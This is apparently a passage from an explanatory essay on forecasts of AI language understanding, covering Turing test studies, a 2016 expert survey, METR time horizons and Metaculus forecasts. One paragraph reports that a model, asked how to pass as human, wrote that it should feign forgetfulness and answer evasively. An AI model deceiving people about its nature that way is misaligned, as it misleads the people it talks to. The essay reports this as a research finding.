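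These results don't settle the 2002 bet between Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, under much harder rules. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer has to fool at least two of the judges and rank as at least as human as two of the three people. Jones and Bergen say that longer tests might be more demanding, and that expert interrogators might do better than the ones they recruited. Their longest test gave interrogators an eighth of the time that Kapor and Kurzweil allow for each interview.

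Models might also do worse in other languages. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) preregistered the prediction that a model would fail in Finland. There is far less text in Finnish than in English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

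Thirty-six people each played one game as judge, with no time limit, and also answered another judge's questions. The model was ChatGPT 5.2. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The prediction was too cautious, perhaps because judges mistook the model's colloquial Finnish for a human's. On 23 occasions a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Only two of those judgements were correct and 15 were wrong, usually because the model had written the answer.

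The result is less conclusive than it sounds. The model passed because the judges did not do significantly better than chance, a fairly easy condition to meet with only 36 games. The figures are consistent with judges being right nearly two-thirds of the time. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that judges couldn't use length as a clue.

Machines are still much less likely than people to pass as human in spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 volunteers held short spoken conversations with nine systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 397 people listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human. They said yes between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. For recordings of two people, they said yes 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

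### Fooling people and understanding them

Li and colleagues also asked people to rate the recordings on 18 qualities. The systems scored close to humans for logical coherence and for remembering what was said earlier. They did much worse on rhythm, emphasis, hesitations such as "um", and emotion. Most of the recordings lasted less than a minute, so there was little to remember or misunderstand. Even so, the ratings suggest that people could tell the systems were machines mainly by how they sounded.

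ELIZA spots key words and turns people's statements back into questions, yet interrogators in a Turing test picked it as the human about as often as they picked GPT-4o without a persona. If the test measured understanding, GPT-4o would have beaten ELIZA easily. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

One reason for these results is that interrogators seldom check whether the other party has understood them. In Jones and Bergen's test, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They most often cited style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase, as the reason for their verdicts. A misunderstanding that could ruin a restaurant booking may do no harm in small talk, and the interrogator may not notice it. When Hinton made his forecast, the computer scientist Hermann Hauser told The Guardian that the important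 part of listening is "figuring out what the guy wants". In a five-minute test, the interrogator wants only to find out whether the other party is a machine, so there is little else to figure out.

A persona can also make a chatbot's mistakes seem excusable. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute a strange answer to his age or limited English.

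Understanding people too well can count against a machine in a Turing test. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write instructions for passing as human. The instructions were to forget details, answer evasively at times and avoid "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". Interrogators in the American study were also fairly accurate when they took ignorance as a sign of a human. Following these instructions would therefore help a program pass more Turing tests but make it a worse assistant.

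The persona made a large difference, apparently because GPT-4.5 couldn't work out from the short prompt alone how to seem human. A person given the same instruction would at least know not to sound like a helpful assistant. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

Turing tests partly measure understanding. A program that regularly gave irrelevant answers would soon arouse suspicion, and interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine in about three-quarters of the short games. But once a machine can follow small talk, its score depends mostly on other things. The success of Turing's forecast is therefore weak evidence about when assistants will understand people. It is better evidence for the forecast Carpenter put a date on, which is about how people treat machines.

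### What researchers expected in 2016

Surveys of researchers are a fairer sample than famous predictions, because the questions are fixed in advance and someone can later score all the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey covered 32 specific tasks, several involving language. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to.

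Researchers saw one of two versions of the question, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Some were asked how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. Others were asked for the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. The two versions should logically produce the same forecasts, but people who were asked for a number of years usually gave earlier dates. For writing a top-forty hit, their median answer was a 50% chance in ten years, while the median answer from researchers asked for the chance within ten years was 27.5%.

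The effect on the whole survey was large. Grace (2017) reported that the typical researcher thought 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not within ten years when asked for a number of years, but only 16 when asked for the probability by a given year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 follow-up survey in which asking for years also made forecasts of human-level AI 57% shorter. Carpenter's forecast was a number of years too, and he might have sounded less confident if Turney had asked him for the probability that it would happen by 2027.

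In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* judged which tasks had become feasible. The table gives the results for eight language tasks. The second column shows the median answer from researchers who were asked to answer in years, and the third combines the answers to both versions of the question.

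| Task | Years to an even chance, asked for years | Years to an even chance, both versions combined | Feasible by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 7 | 8 | No |
| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 10 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 6 | 8.2 | No |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 5 | 7.2 | Yes |
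| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 10 | 9.8 | Yes |
| Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 7 | 9.6 | No |
| Read text aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 10 | 9 | No |

(Grace and colleagues got the combined figures by fitting a curve to each researcher's answers and averaging the curves. This differs from taking a median, which may be why some of the combined figures are earlier.)

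The translation forecast was about when AI would match someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. The paper's summary overstates this, saying that researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024. The question did cover most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Rethink Priorities judged that machines had not reached this standard, but a few months of the seven years remained. That same year, Lenci reported professional quality for many types of text, which is a higher standard over a narrower range. The forecast of seven or eight years was therefore probably close.

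Researchers overestimated how long machines would take to master transcription and to answer open-ended questions. For transcription, their median answer was ten years, or 2026, which was at least three years too late. The combined figure was early 2024, about a year too late.

Telephone banking is the task most like an assistant's work, since callers bring all sorts of requests and may explain them badly. Under the survey's criteria, the machine also had to annoy customers no more than a human operator does. Of the eight forecasts, this one was the most clearly optimistic, because researchers expected such a machine within six years and none had appeared when that period ended in 2022. A single task can't establish a pattern, but this result fits the evidence from tests of conversations, in which models that can answer a complete question still struggle when people explain what they want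 in stages.

Some of the judgements were close. For the history essay, a reader who commented on the scoring asked ChatGPT for 1,200 words on whaling and the industrial revolution, and a teacher gave the result 5 out of 9, which is a good pass but not a high mark. The scorer replied that GPT-4 probably met the standard, though he hadn't looked into it closely. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so that forecast was also about right.

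### How accurate were they overall?

Rethink Priorities also gave the researchers' forecasts a Brier score, a standard measure of how good a set of probabilities is. If *pᵢ* is the probability that a forecaster gave to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for *N* events is

(1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21 across all 32 tasks, and Rethink Priorities concluded that they were fairly accurate.

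That conclusion is a little generous. Ten of the 32 tasks, or 31%, had become feasible. Giving every task a 31% chance would have scored about 0.215, almost exactly the researchers' score. This comparison is harsh, because nobody knew in 2016 that 31% was the right figure, but it suggests that the researchers were better at judging how many tasks would become feasible than at picking which would come first. When Rethink Priorities shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so they had some skill at picking too.

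The forecasts showed no overall bias towards being too early or too late. Multiplying every forecast time by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. But these averages combine errors in opposite directions. AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in generating text and writing code, and more slowly in robotics and playing games. The scoring was also somewhat rough, because it rounded probabilities down to the nearest one the researchers had given, and a different judge might have counted anywhere from 7 to 15 tasks as feasible.

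Researchers soon changed their minds about some language tasks. In the 2019 survey, they gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put the equivalent date in the 2016 survey at 2059, so the forecast moved 25 years earlier in about three years. Grace and colleagues had originally reported 2049 for the 2016 survey, probably because they combined the answers differently. The 2019 survey came soon after a big advance in language models, which may explain the change. If one advance can move a forecast by 15 or 25 years, the original forecast must have had little evidence behind it.

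### Why so many forecasts say ten years

When researchers in the 2016 survey were asked for a number of years, their median answer was exactly ten for 15 of the 32 tasks. These included transcribing speech, assembling Lego, writing a hit song and building a two-legged robot that could outrun the fastest people over five kilometres. It is very unlikely that all of these were equally far away. Ten years is probably what people tend to say when a task looks achievable but they don't yet know how to do it.

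In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. If people always say "about twenty years", no matter when they make the forecast, the figure reflects their attitude more than their knowledge. But nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year range, so this doesn't apply to every forecaster.

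Of the 15 tasks with a median forecast of exactly ten years, six had become feasible by February 2023, though the researchers' answers implied that only two or three would be by then. All six involved language, code or video, and none involved a robot. Because only six and a half years had passed, this check could show that ten-year forecasts were too cautious, but not that they were too optimistic. Even so, more tasks had become feasible than the answers implied, which suggests that researchers who said "ten years" about language in 2016 were typically allowing too much time.

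The famous forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they are not representative of forecasts in general. Turing's first forecast, Minsky's and Lenat's were all too early, and people often cite failures like these as evidence that AI always takes longer than its enthusiasts expect. By 2018 AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI alone, and few people could name more than a handful.

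Readers can get a misleading picture of earlier forecasts if writers retell the wildly optimistic ones more often. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 forecasts are wildly optimistic, and that writers retell one in five of those but one in a hundred of the others. Readers will then come across 20 wildly optimistic forecasts and 9 others. About 69% of the forecasts they know will be wildly optimistic, although the true share is 10%.

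For this reason, the survey deserves more weight than the anecdotes, even though it covers only one group of researchers and one set of questions. It does not support the idea that a ten-year forecast about language must be too early, but it also gives little support to the ten-year figure itself, which the same researchers also gave for Lego and hit songs.

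## What can support a timescale now?

A well-founded forecast would need a measure of how often assistants misunderstand people, results from that measure at several points in time, and a threshold for success. Most figures people use to predict when AI will reach a milestone come from tests of other abilities, such as writing software. Those figures may still be useful, but only if misunderstandings become rarer as those abilities improve.

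### Rising test scores

Models have improved very quickly on some hard tests. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. In August 2025, GPT-5 could do about half of the tasks that take a person two to three hours. Six months later, few tasks in the set were still beyond Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that Opus solved 14 of the set's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

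A test is saturated when models have nearly mastered it, and it can then no longer show how fast they are improving. Researchers replace it with a harder test, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that progress on one test is a poor guide to progress on another. In 2013 a forecaster could have made a fair guess at speech recognition scores for 2015, but couldn't have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018 language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

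Most tests also avoid the problem of interpretation by simulating a user who has a fixed goal and states it accurately and in full. Zhang and colleagues, who built Drift-Bench++, call this the "Oracle Communication Assumption". Of the 16 other recent tests they compared that relax it, eight let the user communicate badly and eight let the user's goal change, but none did both, and none gave the user limited patience. These tests are too new to have a long series of scores.

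The closest thing to a repeated measurement is the experiment with instructions in instalments, which Chen and colleagues largely repeated on newer models. The error rate on Python functions fell to about a quarter of what it had been with the older models, but it hardly changed on the other tasks. Someone could therefore expect the problem to disappear soon or to last indefinitely, depending on whether they extrapolated from the Python results or the database queries.

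### Long tasks and vague ones

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by the time human experts need for a task. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

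where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update based on new tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities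 "are getting harder to measure".

Gains of the same multiple on this scale can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the later gains may be more impressive.

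None of this is strong evidence about vague requests, because METR designed its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that software can check. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a task that involves writing code to match payments across time zones and currencies. It took experts nearly 24 hours on average, and its specification is 3,000 words long. Completing it shows that a model can follow a very long explanation.

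"Book the usual" is the opposite kind of task, short but vague. A person who knows the restaurant can make the booking in two minutes, so the request would be among the easiest on METR's scale, yet an assistant choosing blindly among eight restaurants will usually get it wrong. Task length and vagueness vary separately, so an assistant's time horizon could grow without the assistant getting better at interpreting vague requests.

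METR acknowledged in its original paper that automatic scoring tends to "reduce task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments" (quoted in Witkin, *Against the METR graph*). METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when software checked it.

The November update includes some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have improved somewhat at designing tests, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.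 Designing a test isn't the same as working out what someone wants, but no program can check the answer to either.

### Requests from real colleagues

AI companies also record how often their AI completes work their own employees give it. Employees don't write 3,000-word specifications for most of their requests, so these records include some of the vagueness that METR's tasks leave out.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often its researchers' coding agents (models that do programming work by themselves) succeed. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The failure rate on the shorter tasks therefore fell from 77% to 54%. If failure rates kept falling at the same pace, they would halve about every 14 months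 on the shorter tasks and about every 17 months on the longer ones. Two estimates are a weak basis for this calculation, and an agent can understand a request and still fail for many other reasons.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares this sort of record with the time horizon. He estimates that, on real work, models complete 80% of tasks that are around nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. His OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own figure because he allowed for failures that might be due to faulty tools or to researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks.

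That adjustment is reasonable for measuring how capable the agents are, but a forecast about understanding people needs the ambiguous requests. If OpenAI counted them separately every month and recorded whether the agent had asked what the researcher meant, it would have something close to the missing trend, at least for programmers talking about their work.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six top the institute's index of general capability. So even a top average score across many tests does not guarantee good work for a particular employer.

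### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of general AI look more promising, because some define it partly by a conversation. Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and can revise their forecasts at any time. The table gives the median Metaculus forecasts alongside a 2019 survey of AI researchers. Each range contains the middle half of the forecast probability.

| What people forecast | When they forecast it | Median date | Middle half | Does it require a conversation? |
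|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI | June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | Yes, a Turing test |
| First long, informed, adversarial Turing test that an AI passes | October 2025 | May 2029 | November 2026 to October 2033 | Yes |
| First "general" AI | June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | Yes, a two-hour Turing test |
| Human-level machine intelligence | 2019 | 2060 | – | No |

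Weakly general AI has to meet four conditions, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail. The Turing test for general AI lasts two hours and allows images and audio as well as text. The judges must ask difficult questions that favour the human participants, according to the criteria that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The system also needs general robotic abilities, so an assistant that understood everyone perfectly could still fall short because it couldn't do a physical job.

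The Metaculus question about a long, informed, adversarial Turing test, which had 175 forecasters, is the closest to a forecast about conversation itself. A two-hour test by hostile judges is a better test of understanding than five minutes of small talk, because an early misunderstanding has time to cause problems later. But the judges are still only trying to identify the machine, as in the shorter tests, so the median forecast of May 2029 can't serve as a date for assistants that know what people mean.

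These medians also move a good deal. On Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median for weakly general AI was April 2027 at the end of August 2025. By June 2026, less than ten months later, it had slipped 14 months. Over the next five weeks it slipped another two months, to August 2028, while the median for general AI came forward from February 2033 to October 2032.

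The 2019 survey asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 researchers who had answered a similar question in 2016, and the group's combined forecast for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be random. Some of the jobs would involve understanding customers or patients, but the definition covers nearly the whole economy, so a machine could reach 90% without doing most of the work that depends on vague requests.

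### Faster or slower from here?

Many people who expect rapid change now cite AI's contribution to its own development. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

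The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts "full RSI" less than a year away. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the stage at which AI systems design their own successors without human help. He grants that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. If he is right, any timescale based on the pace of the last few years is too long.

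Those who expect slower progress have several reasons. Naam thinks the real records show a widening gap between tests and ordinary work. He also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* puts the horizon's recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. By then reinforcement learning will take up a sizable share of spending on computing, and developers could presumably increase it so quickly only while that share was small. LeCun's objection to language models also suggests slower progress.

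Both sides are arguing mostly about programming and AI research. Reinforcement learning has helped most with coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer and reward the model immediately. But only the speaker knows whether an assistant has understood "it's fine", and she may never say. Faster AI research would help assistants interpret such remarks if it produced better ways of learning from hesitant or missing feedback. Otherwise coding could improve quickly while interpretation improved at its old pace, much as results on Python functions improved more than results on database queries in the split-instruction experiments.

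### From errors to years

A simple model shows what a forecaster would need to know. Suppose an assistant misreads a proportion *e* of remarks, each independently of the others. By the same formula as in LeCun's argument about tokens, its chance of getting through *n* turns without a misreading is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If an assistant were right on 98% of turns, an invented figure, it would get through about 67% of 20-turn conversations without a mistake (0.98²⁰). At 99.5%, it would get through about 90%. A multiple-choice test with a few hundred questions would hardly show the difference between 98% and 99.5%.

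To go from 2% to 0.5%, the error rate has to halve twice. If *T* is the time it takes to halve, going from *e₀* to a target *e₁* takes

*T* × log₂(*e₀*/*e₁*),

which is two years if errors halve every year and six if they halve every three years. But some remarks may be so ambiguous that no listener could be sure of them. If these account for 1% of remarks, and only the rest of the errors halve each year, the error rate after *t* years is 1% + 1% × 2⁻ᵗ. It never gets down to 0.5%.

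| Years from now | Errors halve every year | Errors halve every three years | Errors halve every year, down to a floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 90% | 78% | 78% |
| 6 | 99% | 90% | 82% |

Each percentage is the share of 20-turn conversations without a misreading. The last two columns are the same after two years, so someone who had tracked the assistant carefully until then couldn't tell whether it would reach 90% in another four years or stay near 82% for good. Failures on OpenAI's delegated tasks have been falling at a rate between those in the first two columns, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody knows whether misreadings fall at the same rate.

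Repair changes the result more than any of these rates. If the assistant or the user catches a proportion *r* of misreadings before they do harm, the rate of harmful misreadings is *e* × (1 − *r*). Catching three-quarters of them immediately reduces a 2% rate to 0.5%, as much as two halvings would. Repair can also bring the rate below the floor, because the speaker can clear up a remark that no listener could interpret alone. With a floor of 1%, catching half of the remaining errors would be enough to reach 0.5%.

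But the assistant has to ask at the right moments. If it asks one question every 20 turns and picks the turn at random, it will catch only one misreading in 20, and the share of conversations without an uncorrected misreading will rise from 67% to 68%. To catch three-quarters of misreadings with the same number of questions, it has to identify which of its readings are doubtful. In the experiments described earlier, assistants were poor at this, but the results also showed that instructions and training can improve it. A forecaster might therefore learn more from how well assistants choose when to ask than from their scores on single remarks.

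Real misreadings aren't independent either. One bad guess can make an assistant misread everything that follows, as with Priya's lamb, and some people are harder for it to understand than others. Suppose it misreads 0.5% of remarks in nine conversations out of ten and 15.5% in the tenth, perhaps because the user speaks Moroccan Arabic. The average is still 2%, but now 82% of conversations contain no misreading, which looks much better than 67%. Among the conversations with the higher error rate, only about 3% contain no misreading.

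### A question that could be scored

No one yet regularly collects the measurements the model needs, but a good forecast question could produce them. It should use real conversations in which both parties can ask questions, and it should compare the assistant with people, so that success doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence.

An organisation independent of the developers would first list topics and languages, drawing partly on what people say to one another, because records of existing assistants omit what people have learned not to bring up with a machine. Before testing anything, it would pick 24 combinations of topic and language at random, such as childcare in Tamil or car repairs in Polish. For each one, it would recruit 40 people who have a question or problem of their own on that topic. Half would type to the assistant and half to a human stranger who speaks the language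 and knows the subject about as well as the task requires.

After each conversation, software would pick five of the user's messages at random. The assistant or the stranger would write down what they now took each message to mean, and the user, without seeing this, would write down what they had meant. The user would then compare the two and say whether the reading was right. Writing their own version first would make users less likely to accept a flattering misreading. Because the readings come at the end, misunderstandings cleared up during the conversation wouldn't count. Other speakers of the language could check a sample, since people are sometimes wrong about what they meant.

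That gives 2,400 messages for the assistant and 2,400 for the strangers. If each misreads about 2%, the difference between their rates will have a standard error of roughly 0.4 percentage points, or somewhat more because messages from the same conversation resemble each other. It would be reasonable to pass the assistant if the organisation can be 95% confident that its rate is less than one percentage point above the strangers'. An assistant exactly as good as the strangers would pass about four times in five.

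The assistant should also be no more than ten points worse than the strangers in any of the 24 combinations, because a good average can hide a bad failure in one of them. With only 100 messages for each side, a tighter limit would fail good assistants by chance.

Forecasters should then give the probability that at least one assistant on public sale will pass by each of several dates, including July 2027, when Carpenter's ten years are up, and perhaps the ends of 2029 and 2032. Asking for a number of years tends to produce earlier dates, so half the forecasters could instead estimate how many years it will take, which would show how much the wording matters.

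Somebody also has to run the test. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) drew five forecasters and resolved as "Ambiguous" about a month after it opened. A sponsor should pay for several annual rounds in advance, and the rules should say that a cancelled round voids that year's question instead of counting as a failure. Using new users each year would keep developers from training on the answers. By the third or fourth round, the error rates would begin to show how long they take to halve.
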